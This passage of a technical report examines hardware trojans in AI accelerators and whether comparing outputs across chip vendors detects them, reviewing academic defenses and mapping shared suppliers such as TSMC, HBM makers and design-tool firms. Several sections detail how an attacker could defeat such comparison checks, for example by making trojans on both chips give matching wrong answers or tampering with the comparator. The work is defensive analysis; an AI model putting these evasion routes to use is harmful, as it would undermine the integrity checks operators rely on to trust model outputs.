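For example, a circuit that adds two 4-bit numbers has 256 possible inputs. Suppose that two such circuits, each with one particular fault, are both wrong on the same 8 inputs but give the same wrong sum on only 2 of them. A comparator would catch the other 6 and miss those 2, so d is 254/256, or about 0.99. Eckhardt and Lee's definition of a joint failure would count all 8. The hardware measure, d, is more relevant to a cross-vendor check because the operator mainly wants to know that something is wrong.

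Mitra and colleagues reported in 1999 that different implementations are not always more reliable than identical ones when units break independently. This is because two copies of one circuit can break in different places and then give different wrong outputs. The case for diversity is clear when a single cause affects both copies in the same way, as a shared trojan does.

### When an attacker chooses the failures

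All this work concerns accidental faults, and the formulas don't apply very well to sabotage. Eckhardt and Lee assume that versions are drawn at random from a population and that inputs arrive by chance. An attacker can choose which designs to corrupt and may be able to supply the input too.

The hardware measure, d, can be very misleading because it is an average. Suppose two accelerators of different design both contain trojans that produce the same wrong output when given one particular 64-bit number. Across all possible 64-bit inputs, they agree on a wrong answer once in about 18 quintillion. Their d is therefore almost exactly 1, the best possible score, but the attacker can defeat the comparison at any time by supplying that number.

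The question of what the failures have in common still applies to trojans. The students' programs failed together on hard inputs, but trojans in different vendors' chips tend to activate together only if someone designs them to. If two unconnected attackers each corrupted one vendor's chip and chose rare triggers, the trojans would almost never activate on the same input, so independence is a better assumption here than it was for the students' programs. The danger is that a single attacker corrupts both chips. Few organizations could corrupt even one vendor's accelerator, and one that has done so probably has a better than average chance of corrupting a second, much as a program is more likely to fail on an input that made another program fail.

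To defeat a comparison between two vendors' chips, the attacker needs three things:

1. Access to both designs, or to some later stage in the making of both chips.
2. Triggers that fire on the same computation.
3. Wrong answers that agree closely enough to satisfy the comparator.

Using different vendors helps most by making it harder for an attacker to get access to both chips. A trojan's circuitry has to fit the design around it, so the attacker can't simply copy it from one chip to the other. The attacker has to find a second insider or break into a second company, redo the engineering and risk discovery twice. A programmable trojan like that of Warnecke and colleagues would require access both before and after delivery for each vendor. All of this is easier if the vendors share a supplier who can tamper with both chips.

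Triggering both trojans together is easier, because the comparison sends the same input to both chips. However, the two accelerators may divide the same matrices differently and store numbers in different formats, so one prompt may not produce the same bits in corresponding places on both. If the trojans are triggered by particular bit patterns, the attacker would have to work out a separate trigger for each chip, but someone who knows both designs and the model could do this in advance.

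The payload determines how hard it is to make the wrong answers agree. A crude payload that flips a bit in some multiplier would probably produce different errors on different designs, and the comparator would detect the mismatch. But an attacker who controls both chips can design the two trojans to produce the same wrong answer. In the earlier example of a model that reviews software, both trojans could raise the score for "safe" by the same amount. Agreement is even easier to achieve if the attacker loads the same altered weights into both trojans. The two chips are then in effect running the same tampered model, and their results should agree about as well as those of two trojan-free chips running the original model.

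So most of the protection comes from the difficulty of getting into a second vendor. Once an attacker has done that, differences between the circuits add engineering work but do little to stop the attack. They also give the attacker more chances to make a mistake. If one trigger misfires or the wrong answers don't quite match, the comparator raises an alarm and the attacker may lose both trojans. An attacker might prefer to tamper with the comparator instead of the second chip.

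### Why accident data give no failure rate for attacks

It would be useful to estimate the chance that a cross-vendor check misses an attack. Littlewood and colleagues describe a standard method for accidental failures. To be 99% confident that a safety system fails on no more than one demand in a thousand, one needs to see it handle about 4,600 demands without a failure. If the true rate were one in a thousand, a run that long without a failure would happen only 1% of the time.

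By the same arithmetic, an operator who compares a billion answers and finds no unexplained mismatch could be 99% confident that mismatches occur less than about five times in a billion. But Littlewood and colleagues stress that such estimates are extrapolations that work only if future inputs resemble the ones already tested. An attacker who has not yet used the trigger has had no effect on any of the billion comparisons. And if the attacker has corrupted both chips, the operator will record a successful attack as another match.

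Multiplying two vendors' estimated trojan rates gives the chance that both ship a trojan only if the two events are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that even for accidental faults, experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems require. For trojans, even the individual rates are unknown, because there are no confirmed cases to count. Someone who guesses that each vendor has a one in a thousand chance of shipping a trojan, and concludes that the chance for both is one in a million, has assumed that the same attacker would not target both.

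## How has chip diversity been used against trojans?

Since at least 2009, researchers have designed systems meant to work correctly even when some of their chips or circuits contain trojans. Most of these designs assume that an attacker who corrupts one component will not also corrupt the one that checks it. They differ mainly in whether they vary the program, the processor or a small part of a circuit. None of the prototypes below compared commercial processors from two companies or involved a data-center accelerator, so they are better evidence of how to build a comparison than of how independent real vendors are.

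### Different programs on the same processor

Software is the cheapest thing to vary. *SAFER PATH* (Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby, 2012) describes a 2009 proposal by McIntyre and colleagues to run different versions of a program on identical processors. The versions do the same job with different instructions, for instance because a compiler has translated the source code in different ways. The system compares their outputs and adjusts the level of trust assigned to each processor. A trojan triggered by a certain sequence of instructions may activate in one version and not in another.

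Hasan, Cruz and colleagues measured how often that happens in their 2021 paper, *Software Variants for Hardware Trojan Detection and Resilience in COTS Processors* (COTS means commercial off-the-shelf). Their method needs only one processor, which runs two versions of a program one after the other and compares the results. If the results differ, it runs a third version and takes the majority result. The researchers generated the versions with a standard compiler and chose those whose instruction sequences were least alike.

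They first looked for combinations of signals that an attacker could use as a trigger. While a simulated processor ran the first version of a program, they found 18,742 sets of four rarely active internal signals that came on at the same time. Only 2,830 of these sets also occurred while the second version ran, so about 85% of the triggers would have activated in the first version but not the second. Triggers that combined more signals recurred even less often.

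The researchers then put nine handmade trojans into a different simulated processor, which was running an encryption program:

| Number of trojans | Activated in | Results of the first two versions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | First version only | First wrong, second right | Detected and corrected |
| 2 | Both versions | First right, second wrong | Detected and corrected |
| 2 | Both versions | Wrong in different ways | Detected but not corrected |
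| 1 | Both versions | Wrong in the same way | Missed |

The trojan that escaped detection altered the part of an instruction that contained the text to be encrypted. That text was the same in every version, so every version produced the same wrong result.

This miss probably matters more for AI than a score of eight out of nine suggests. Recompiling a neural network changes the instructions and perhaps the order of the arithmetic, but not the weights or the input, so a trojan triggered by a particular number in the data could activate in every version.

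The comparison also runs on the processor under suspicion. Hasan and colleagues recognize that an attacker could design a trojan to disable it, and they suggest compiling the comparison in several ways as well. Their method does not cover trojans that leak data all the time or stop the processor from working, and it may miss trojans in the processor's cache memory. The method's main advantage is that it works on processors already in use without new hardware, although every protected program has to run at least twice.

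### Different processors with a vote

Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby, researchers at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, looked for a way to use suspect chips safely, because the Australian military has to buy commercial chips and cannot be sure they are free of trojans.

In a 2012 design, three processors run the same program in step. A small separate circuit compares every request they make to read or write memory. If at least two requests match, the circuit carries out that request. If all three differ, it discards them and resets the processors.

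The processors must behave identically from the outside but differ inside, because otherwise they could all contain the same trojan. Beaumont and colleagues proposed that independent companies each design a processor to the same specification, using different design tools, and that independent foundries manufacture them. An attacker would then need "large scale collusion" to put matching trojans into several of the processors.

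The prototype had none of this variety, since it used 30 copies of one processor design on a single reconfigurable chip. The researchers argue that their results hold anyway, because variety is only meant to keep the processors from sharing a trojan. That seems right for the voting circuit. But the prototype could not show whether anyone can obtain processors that differ inside and still match request for request, which may well be the harder part.

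The researchers simulated trojans by interfering with the processors. When they made one processor in a group of three issue a wrong request, the program continued correctly every time. When they made two processors issue the same wrong request, the two outvoted the third and the request went through.

The design also tries to limit leaks, which comparing results cannot detect. It moves a running program from one group of processors to another, so that each processor handles only fragments of the data. In one test, a program expanded a 128-bit encryption key into a longer series of keys and moved to a new group after every 32 bits, so no processor had access to more than 32 bits at a time. The moves made the program about 2.3 times slower, whereas voting alone did not slow it down. Splitting up the data this way would probably protect a large AI model less well than a short key, since an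 accelerator that holds even a small share of the weights could leak a lot.

The owner has to trust the circuit that does the voting and switching, but this circuit can be small. The version that served all 30 processors used less than half as much logic as a single processor. Such a circuit is much easier to inspect, or to have made at a trusted plant, than a whole processor. The design does not protect against trojans in the memory chips.

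A year later, in *Hardware Trojan Resistant Computation using Heterogeneous COTS Processors*, Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby (2013) dropped the requirement that the processors match request for request. They had concluded that such processors were hard to buy off the shelf. They also worried that a common interface might make it easier to insert the same trojan into every processor after manufacture.

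The new design accepts processors with entirely different architectures, and works as follows:

1. A programmer compiles the program separately for each processor, which runs its own copy from its own local memory.
2. When a processor needs the shared memory or an input or output device, it submits a request to the voting circuit.
3. The circuit waits until all the processors have submitted their requests, compares them, and carries out the request if they agree.

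The programs must make the same requests in the same order, but the processors can work differently between requests. In the experiments, the vote had to be unanimous, and any out-of-order request halted the system.

This time the prototype used three different processor designs, but they were again on one reconfigurable chip, so one foundry had made all the silicon and one company's software had laid out all three designs. The researchers consider it very unlikely that many different processors would contain identical or cooperating trojans, but the prototype couldn't test this.

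The protection made programs much slower. A program that finds the prime numbers below 5,000 took 732 seconds on the slowest of the three processors alone and 1,436 seconds on the protected system. The main reason is that the processors submitted about 200 requests for every line of the program, and each request had to wait for the slowest processor. Beaumont and colleagues had not tried to reduce the number of requests, and they point out that a programmer could protect only the most important data. They also got a remote-desktop viewer to run at an acceptable speed.

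This design resembles a cross-vendor check more than any other in this section. It runs one program on different chips, using different compilers, and compares the results at agreed points. The main difference is that its programs, which find primes, check a password and display a remote desktop, have exact answers, so the voting circuit can require identical requests. Accelerators from different vendors would often fail such a test even without a trojan, because they round differently.

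### Different circuits inside one chip

A chip designer who buys licensed blocks can apply the same idea within a single chip by buying blocks with the same function from several vendors and taking a vote on their outputs. *System-Level Protection(SLP) and Hardware Trojan detection in 3PIP cores using Voting Techniques* describes a weighted version, in which the voter tracks how much each vendor's block has contributed to the final output and weights the next vote accordingly. The scheme assumes that no two trojans affect the same bit at the same time.

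Weighting votes by past accuracy makes sense for a block that is often wrong, but it seems less suitable for a trojan that stays dormant for years and then activates once. The infected block would have a perfect record until then, so its vote would count at least as much as any other.

Rajendran and colleagues took a similar approach in 2013 in work on high-level synthesis, in which software turns the description of an algorithm into a circuit. In *SecCheck*, Kalayappan and Sarangi describe this as one of several methods that get equivalent components from different vendors and compare their results while the chip runs.

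Buying several versions of everything is costly, so other researchers have generated them automatically from one design. Hamlet, Mayo and colleagues did this at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and reported it in *Diversity for Microelectronics Lifecycle Security* (2018). One of their methods adds a random logic gate to a small part of a circuit, then more gates that restore the original output. Doing this ten times enlarged their test circuits by about 5% on average and slowed them by about 3%. A more drastic method, which inverts some signals under random conditions and then corrects for the inversion, roughly doubled the circuits' size and reduced their speed by more than 30%.

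The researchers acknowledge that the variants have a serious limitation. The software makes each variant give the same output as the original for every input, so if the original design already contains a trojan that changes the output, all the variants will reproduce the change and a vote among them will pass it. The variants can still disrupt trojans that leak secrets through timing or power consumption, and they make tampering at a later stage harder.

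With accelerators too, different circuits help only if the designs diverged before the trojan was inserted. If two vendors license the same infected circuit block, both chips contain the trojan, however much the rest of their circuitry differs.

Hamlet and colleagues also calculated how much it helps to choose units at random. Suppose that n different units can do a job and that an attacker has corrupted one of them without knowing which will be used. If the system picks one unit at random, the attack succeeds with probability 1/n. If it makes three separate random picks and takes a majority vote, the corrupted unit has to come up at least twice:

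P(attack succeeds) = 3 × (1/n)² × (1 − 1/n) + (1/n)³

With ten units, one of them corrupted, taking a majority vote among three random picks reduces the attacker's chance from 10% to 2.8%. With two units the chance stays at 50%, because three picks always include a repeat, and the corrupted unit is as likely to be repeated as the clean one. An operator with equal numbers of two vendors' chips would therefore gain nothing from a majority vote among three randomly chosen machines, and would do better to send the computation to both vendors' chips deliberately.

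Another of their calculations covers systems that switch to a new variant after every attack. An attacker who makes enough attempts to expect one success on average has about a 63% chance of at least one success, but only an 8% chance of at least three. With a fixed system, an attacker who finds a weakness once can keep using it. However, the calculation assumes the attacker has to search for a weakness. Someone who planted a trojan in the original design already knows its trigger, and variants that preserve the circuit's behavior also preserve the trigger.

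The Sandia researchers had more success when they used machine learning, rather than comparison, to identify suspicious parts of a design. They deleted or scrambled those parts and kept each change only if the circuit still worked in simulation. This disabled the trojans in 17 of 21 encryption circuits known to contain them. But the method requires the design files, which the buyer of a finished accelerator doesn't have.

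In *ResiLogic*, Sheikh, Shoker and colleagues (2024) built diverse circuits from small interchangeable modules. They tested a 16-bit adder made from four 4-bit adders. They had ten versions of the 4-bit adder, with 20 to 37 gates each, and could combine them in many ways. They simulated faults that permanently fix a gate's output at 0 or 1, and measured how often all the copies of the circuit gave the same wrong answer. The probability of failure was about 0.7 with three identical copies, the same as for a single circuit, and below 0.1 with the most diverse combinations. On average, the diverse circuits were no larger than three identical copies.

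This result doesn't show how much protection two vendors' chips would provide. The simulation put the same fault into each module that the copies shared, so copies with little in common were almost bound to do well. In another simulation, the attack hit one module in every copy, and voting could not mask the damage even when the copies were diverse. An attacker with access to both vendors' chips is in much the same position. Sheikh and colleagues suggest using their method for the grids of multipliers and adders in chips such as Google's TPU, but they tested it only on adders.

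### Duplicating the sensitive parts of one accelerator

*Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Network Accelerators* (Sun, Halak and Kazmierski, 2025) covers AI hardware, but it deals with small image-recognition circuits for devices such as cars rather than data-center chips. Its defense copies some of the accelerator's own units without varying their design.

They simulated accelerators that recognize traffic signs, inserting one trojan at a time, to find out which units needed protection. A trojan in the unit that selects the final answer made the accelerator misread every image. A trojan in the units that limit each intermediate value to between 0 and 6 made it misread 68% to 91% of images. Trojans in the multipliers that do the main arithmetic had almost no effect.

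The researchers therefore made three copies of only the most sensitive units and had the copies vote. This enlarged the circuit by 6% to 10%, whereas they estimated that protecting every unit would enlarge it by 99%. An attacker limited to one trojan would do best to put it in an unprotected unit, which would make the accelerator misread 9% to 14% of images. It misread 4% to 9% without any trojan.

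They also tested a version that needs less extra circuitry, in which a few shared checking units examine the working units in turn. It added less than half a percent to the size of the circuit. But an infected unit can produce wrong results until it is checked, a wait of at most 148 clock cycles in these accelerators.

These low overheads depend on the assumption that the attacker is weak and can alter only one unit. If the attacker alters a unit and one of its two copies, the vote fails. Sun and colleagues also leave out trojans inserted when a circuit block is first designed. For those, they advise using trustworthy companies.

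The finding that the multipliers need little protection depends on the trojan tested, which only made multiplication less precise. If a trojan altered the weights, like the one Warnecke and colleagues built, the multipliers and the units that select the final answer would correctly process the wrong numbers, and three copies of those units would give the same result.

### What if the vendors collude?

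Kalayappan and Sarangi, of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, object to comparing two vendors' products because it assumes that the vendors do not collude. They consider that assumption too risky for critical systems. A single attacker inside both companies would have the same effect as collusion.

The proposed alternative is to check the fast commercial processors with slower ones that the owner trusts. These "home-grown" processors come from the owner's own organization or from a small trusted group, such as the companies in the US Defense Department's Trusted Foundry Program. They can be years behind the commercial processors in performance, as long as they compute correctly.

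Kalayappan and Sarangi divide a program into tasks so that fast commercial processors spend less time waiting for slow home-grown ones to check their work. When a commercial processor finishes a task, it immediately starts the next, while a home-grown one repeats the first task and compares the results. The system sends nothing to an outside device until the home-grown processors have verified the task that produced the output and all the tasks that it depends on. A trojan may therefore corrupt calculations inside the system for a while, but the wrong results don't reach outside devices.

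The slow processor does not need to fully repeat every task. Some solutions take long to find but are quick to verify, so the slow processor can just check the commercial processor's answer. In other cases, the commercial processor can send hints that help the slow one work faster.

In simulations with home-grown processors half as fast as the commercial ones, checking typically delayed results by 10% to 17%, and by as much as 33% when there was only one home-grown processor. Running everything on the home-grown processors would have taken twice as long as using the commercial ones unchecked. The test programs were small, usually with fewer than ten tasks, and none was a large neural network. The researchers say the extra processors take up a lot of space and power.

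A home-grown accelerator would probably be much less than half as fast as a leading commercial one. If it were 20 times slower, the owner would need 20 of them for each commercial chip to repeat all the work, or could use one to check about 5% of it. Such spot checks might still be worthwhile, because a slow checker that an attacker can't reach may be more useful than a fast one from a company the attacker could also infiltrate.

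Even a home-grown chip is rarely independent of outside suppliers. Hamlet and colleagues point out that trusted design projects also use purchased circuit blocks and commercial design software. Unless the owner avoids the commercial vendor's suppliers, the checker and the chip it checks could still get the same trojan from a shared supplier.

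## Do different accelerator vendors have separate supply chains?

Accelerator vendors mostly don't have separate supply chains. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes the main silicon for most leading accelerators. Outside China, three companies (SK hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor.

The firmest evidence is in annual reports to the US securities regulator. The *Business* chapter of NVIDIA's 2026 report lists TSMC and Samsung as foundries, all three HBM makers as memory suppliers, and CoWoS, a TSMC process, as the packaging technology. AMD relies on TSMC for every GPU made at 7 nanometers or below, which includes all its current accelerators. AMD's filing mentions only "a limited number" of memory suppliers, but Micron announced in June 2025 that its memory goes into the MI350, and AMD has confirmed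 Samsung as another source.

Google and Amazon publish much less about their suppliers, so their rows below rely on trade reporting. Tom's Hardware and heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) cover Google's eighth-generation TPUs. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) covers Amazon's current chip in unusual detail. The Intel row comes from *Crescent Island* (Mohan and Jiang, 2026), a set of slides by two of the chip's architects.

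| Accelerator | Designer and partners | Foundry | Memory | Packaging | Licensed blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Blackwell | NVIDIA | TSMC | SK hynix, Micron, Samsung | TSMC's CoWoS | Some, unnamed |
| AMD Instinct MI350 | AMD | TSMC | Micron, Samsung | Tongfu joint ventures, SPIL and KYEC for AMD's chips in general | Some, unnamed |
| Google TPU 8t and 8i | Google, with Broadcom (8t) and reportedly MediaTek (8i) | TSMC | HBM, maker unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
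| Amazon Trainium3 | Amazon's Annapurna Labs, with Alchip | TSMC | SK hynix, Micron | TSMC's CoWoS | Synopsys data links, perhaps some Marvell circuitry |
| Intel Crescent Island | Intel | Unconfirmed | LPDDR5X, maker unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Huawei | SMIC, and TSMC for some units | Samsung and SK hynix in some units | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| IBM Spyre | IBM | Samsung | LPDDR5, maker unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

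The table has no column for design tools because vendors rarely publish which ones they used for a particular chip. AMD, for example, says it relies on outside tools but doesn't name them.

Some of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips reportedly contain foreign parts, although Ascend chips are often treated as the product of an entirely Chinese supply chain that includes SMIC, the country's largest foundry. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the research firm TechInsights had taken apart several 910C units and found silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. A month earlier, Huawei had announced its own memory for the next generation, the Ascend 950.

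### TSMC and its packaging lines

An attacker with enough access at TSMC could tamper with two vendors' accelerators without breaking into either vendor. AMD warns investors that its manufacturers also work for some of its competitors. According to Patel and colleagues, Amazon's Trainium3, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin and part of AMD's MI450X are all among the first to use TSMC's N3P manufacturing process.

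*A2* (Yang, Hicks, Dong and colleagues, 2016) shows that an attacker at a foundry can insert a trojan by working from a processor's finished layout. The researchers added a tiny analog circuit that charged up whenever a certain wire switched on and off rapidly, and eventually flipped a bit that gave an ordinary program full control. Such a trojan can be as small as one logic gate. They had the chip manufactured, and the attack worked.

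However, their processor was small and its design was public, so they knew which bit to flip. NVIDIA's Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, and the foundry receives a layout with no description of what each one is for. An attacker would have to work out where the chip handles weights or logits, find room for the trojan, and then repeat the work for the second vendor's chip. Stolen design files from both vendors would make this much easier. The attack is plausible for a state with people inside TSMC, but it needs deep knowledge of both designs.

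An easier but less powerful attack would be to tamper with one of the small ready-made circuits that TSMC also supplies to its customers in libraries. The altered circuit would end up in many vendors' chips, and the attacker wouldn't have to study any of them. But a typical library circuit handles only a few bits at a time, too few to detect a particular prompt or select a useful wrong answer. The tampering would probably cause different errors on different chips, which a comparator would catch.

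Trainium3 offers an unusual partial defense against tampering within a single foundry. Patel and colleagues report that the chip has two sets of masks, one owned by Alchip and the other by Annapurna. A trojan added to only one set would be missing from chips made with the other, so comparing the two versions could expose some tampering at TSMC. The comparison would not expose a trojan already in the design, and customers would need Amazon to tell them which version they had.

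Packaging overlaps almost as much. CoWoS mounts the processor and its memory on an interposer, a layer of fine wiring that carries data between them. In principle, a chip hidden in the interposer could change that data. In Trainium3, the chip would have to keep up with 9.6 gigabits per second on every memory pin, and the attacker would need the wiring plan and some idea of how the accelerator arranges its data. That looks harder than changing a mask. But Trainium3's interposers already contain thousands of tiny passive silicon components, so one more piece of silicon might not attract attention.

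Accelerator vendors may become less dependent on TSMC for packaging before they do for chip fabrication. *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026) reports that TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines are fully booked through 2027 and that Intel's EMIB is the only credible alternative. Google's reported booking with Intel is for 2028. *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* (Shilov, 2026) also reports that Google has chosen a version of EMIB for its next TPU. Neither report is an announcement by Google. In November 2026, Microsoft became the first company to commit publicly to EMIB (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*).

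If Google does switch, its TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs will go through different packaging plants but will probably still contain memory from the same companies. Intel has approved HBM from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron for its new package, according to GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026).

### The three memory makers

A large model's weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the accelerator reads them repeatedly. Each HBM stack has a base layer of control circuitry that all its data passes through. A trojan in that layer could swap one weight for another, even if the vendor's own design were free of tampering.

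It's much harder to make two vendors' chips produce the same wrong answer this way. Each stack holds only part of the model, and vendors split the data differently. Trainium3 has four stacks, Google's TPU 8t has six, and its TPU 8i has eight, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). A stack also receives only addresses and bits, with nothing to identify which model they belong to. The attacker doesn't need to understand the accelerator's arithmetic but does need to know how each vendor's hardware and software lay out a model in memory, which a software update can change. The trojan would also have to adjust the check bits that accelerators use to detect memory errors.

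Vendors can change memory makers from one generation to the next. Amazon used Samsung's memory in Trainium2 and switched to SK hynix and Micron for Trainium3 because their memory is faster. NVIDIA buys from all three, so two Blackwell GPUs may contain memory from different companies. An operator worried about one memory maker could ask vendors for units with memory from another, but AMD reports an industry-wide memory shortage, which leaves buyers little choice.

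Accelerators that use different types of memory may still get it from the same makers. Intel's Crescent Island uses LPDDR5X, a low-power memory common in phones and laptops, but SK hynix, Samsung and Micron are the leading makers of that too. The foundry and memory businesses are also becoming more connected. SK hynix announced in 2024 that TSMC would make the base layer for its HBM4 stacks.

### Licensed blocks, design partners and design tools

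A chip with one company's brand may be partly designed by others. Broadcom was Google's only partner on the TPU for about a decade before MediaTek joined. According to Peddie's *Ironwood chetyorka*, Google leads the overall design, Broadcom develops the high-performance cores, and MediaTek handles input and output and coordinates with TSMC. ServeTheHome reports that the input-output die on the TPU 8i also combines results from different chips. Someone who tampered with that die could therefore change those results.

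Broadcom works for several other companies that design their own accelerators. Heise online says it is involved in AI chips for all the big cloud companies, but that may be too broad, since Patel and colleagues credit Trainium3 to Annapurna and Alchip. An operator who checks a TPU 8t against another Broadcom-assisted chip relies on Broadcom to keep the two projects well separated. An engineer who worked on both might already have much of the design knowledge that an outsider would have to steal.

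Synopsys, which sells design software and finished circuit blocks, licensed Amazon the circuits that drive Trainium3's links to other chips. A large model runs across many accelerators that constantly exchange intermediate results, so a trojan in these circuits could alter a computation without affecting the matrix units. The links carry error-checking codes, but these are meant to catch accidental errors, and an attacker who changes the data can compute a new code to match. Even if another vendor licensed the same infected block, the attacker would need to know what each vendor's accelerators send over their links to make them produce the same wrong answers.

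Patel and colleagues expect two versions of Trainium4, one of which will connect chips using NVIDIA's NVLink and an additional small chip to support it. That version would be a weaker check on an NVIDIA GPU than Trainium3 is, because both it and the GPU would use NVIDIA technology to carry data. The Chinese technology site 智东西 (2026) reports in *AWS年终技术演讲炸场* that Amazon plans to release Trainium4 in the second half of 2027.

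Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the market for design tools, which is about as concentrated as the market for memory. An attacker who corrupts a design tool doesn't have to study each chip in advance, as they would with any other shared supplier, because the tool reads the design as part of its normal work. Synopsys's software, for instance, can insert ready-made multipliers from a library, so a tampered multiplier with a fixed trigger could end up in two competing accelerators. Shared number formats would make the trojan more likely to activate in both. Trainium3 and Crescent Island both support MXFP4, an open 4-bit format, so the same weight may be represented by the same bits on each.

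There are good reasons to doubt this would work. Accelerator designers put great effort into their multipliers, so they may not use the library's. They also routinely check that the gates a tool produces match the original description, sometimes with software from a competing toolmaker. This check should find added circuitry unless the attacker can defeat the checking software too.

Chip vendors are starting to use AI as another design tool. ServeTheHome reports that Google used AI models to reduce the TPU 8t's power consumption and to save area on both new chips. Amazon had AI agents run hundreds of power-saving experiments on Trainium4, which made one important circuit 30% more efficient. If two vendors used the same AI model to edit their circuits, that model would be a shared supplier, as Synopsys is. It is not publicly known whether any two vendors do this.

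### Host processors, network cards and management firmware

An accelerator receives its input and returns its output through a host processor. A tampered host could change the prompt before it reaches the accelerator or the answer afterwards. If both vendors' accelerators sit in servers with the same infected host processor, both replicas can go wrong in the same way. The attacker only needs to understand the software that handles requests, not either accelerator. This makes the host a more attractive target than the matrix units in some ways, and operators can easily overlook it when they count vendors.

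Complete racks from one vendor reduce this overlap. NVIDIA sells its Blackwell GPUs with its own Grace processors, and Google now pairs the TPU 8i with its own Axion processors instead of the Intel-compatible ones it used before. AMD's *Form 10-K/A* (2026) describes the Helios rack, which combines AMD's own processors, GPUs and networking. But Grace and the first Axion processors contain the same licensed core, Arm's Neoverse V2. A trojan in Arm's design could reach both hosts, although NVIDIA and Google each built the rest of their own processor.

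Cloud customers have less control over what their machines share. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) covers a keynote in which Amazon's cloud chief promoted NVIDIA GPUs that run behind Amazon's Nitro security hardware and EFA network adapters. Amazon also uses Nitro and EFA in its Trainium servers. A customer who rents both to check one against the other gets accelerators from two designers, but Amazon supplies the hardware in front of both. Tampering with that hardware could feed both accelerators the same altered prompt, though encrypting data all the way to the host's software makes this much harder. Customers may be able to avoid the problem from 2027, because Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 to outside companies, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026).

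Most servers also contain a small management computer that lets administrators restart the machine and update its firmware remotely. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes the management chip for most servers, and a few firms supply much of the software that runs on it. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in one widely used version of this software, AMI's MegaRAC, that let an attacker bypass the login.

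A management computer doesn't do any of the arithmetic, and it can't easily install a fake version of an accelerator's firmware because vendors sign their firmware. But it could help an attacker take over the host, and it might provide the access after delivery that a programmable trojan like the one from Warnecke and colleagues needs. Attacking it takes less knowledge of chip design than attacking any other shared part. It is also the easiest shared part to replace or isolate, since an operator can put the two vendors' servers on separate management networks.

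### How much a shared supplier reduces the benefit

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows why these overlaps matter. Suppose each vendor has a 0.01 probability of shipping a trojan through some fault of its own, independently of the other. If they share no supplier, the chance that both do is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, so adding a second vendor cuts the risk a hundredfold.

Now add a supplier that serves both vendors and has a probability q = 0.001 of putting a trojan into both chips. Then

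P(both chips have a trojan) = q + (1 − q) × p² = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011.

A single vendor's chip now has a trojan with probability of about 0.011, so the second vendor reduces the risk only tenfold.

| Arrangement | Chance that every vendor's chip has a trojan | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 1.1% | None |
| Two vendors, same supplier | 0.11% | 10 times |
| Three vendors, same supplier | 0.10% | 11 times |
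| Two vendors, each with its own supplier | 0.012% | 91 times |

Moving one of the two vendors to a different supplier greatly reduces the risk, but adding a third vendor that uses the same supplier barely reduces it. The shared supplier becomes the larger risk once q exceeds p², which here is only 1 in 10,000. Better security at the vendors lowers p, so the shared supplier then accounts for more of the remaining risk.

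The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats any attack through the shared supplier as a complete success. If only one such attack in ten produced matching wrong answers on both chips, the chance of an undetected attack would be about 0.02%, and the second vendor would reduce the risk roughly fiftyfold. One in ten seems high for HBM but may be too low for a shared host processor. The calculation is too optimistic in another respect, because it assumes that nobody targets both vendors separately.

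The benefit to an operator therefore depends on which attackers it is worried about. Adding AMD GPUs is a good precaution against a rogue engineer at NVIDIA, but a much weaker one against an attacker inside TSMC.

### What NIST recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats different designs and different supply chains as separate precautions. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (NIST, 2021), volume 2 of Special Publication 800-160, recommends diversity to limit common-mode failures, especially attacks that exploit a weakness several components share. It lists six kinds of diversity, including design diversity and supply-chain diversity (getting critical components through several independent supply chains). Using both NVIDIA and AMD GPUs provides design diversity but only partial supply-chain diversity.

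NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53, has separate entries for diverse technologies and diverse sources. Control SC-29, "Heterogeneity", calls for a diverse set of technologies and mentions supply-chain attacks as a cause of common-mode failures. SR-3(1), an enhancement to another control, calls for a diverse set of sources. According to SP 800-53, diversity also adds complexity and management work, which can lead to configuration mistakes.

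Both are optional. NIST doesn't include either in its standard sets of controls for US federal systems, not even the set for high-impact systems. Neither publication specifies how independent two suppliers must be, so an operator could use two accelerators made by the same foundry and still claim to follow the advice on heterogeneity.

### Which pairs have different foundries

A few pairs of accelerators available now come from different foundries as well as different designers, but each pair has drawbacks. IBM's Spyre is probably the clearest example. IBM announced in 2024 that Samsung would make it. It is an inference chip, so it can't repeat a large training run, and buyers need an IBM mainframe or Power server to use it.

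An older NVIDIA card can also serve as an independent check. Samsung made the silicon for the A40, a data-center GPU from 2020, so an A40 and a current AMD accelerator have different designers and foundries. The A40 has only 48 gigabytes of memory and is slow by today's standards, but it might be enough for spot checks. Checking an A40 against a newer NVIDIA GPU would help only against tampering at the foundry, because NVIDIA designed both. Groq's first inference chip shares even less of the supply chain, because GlobalFoundries made it and it keeps its data in on-chip memory instead of HBM. Groq has since licensed its technology to NVIDIA, so its later chips may be less independent.

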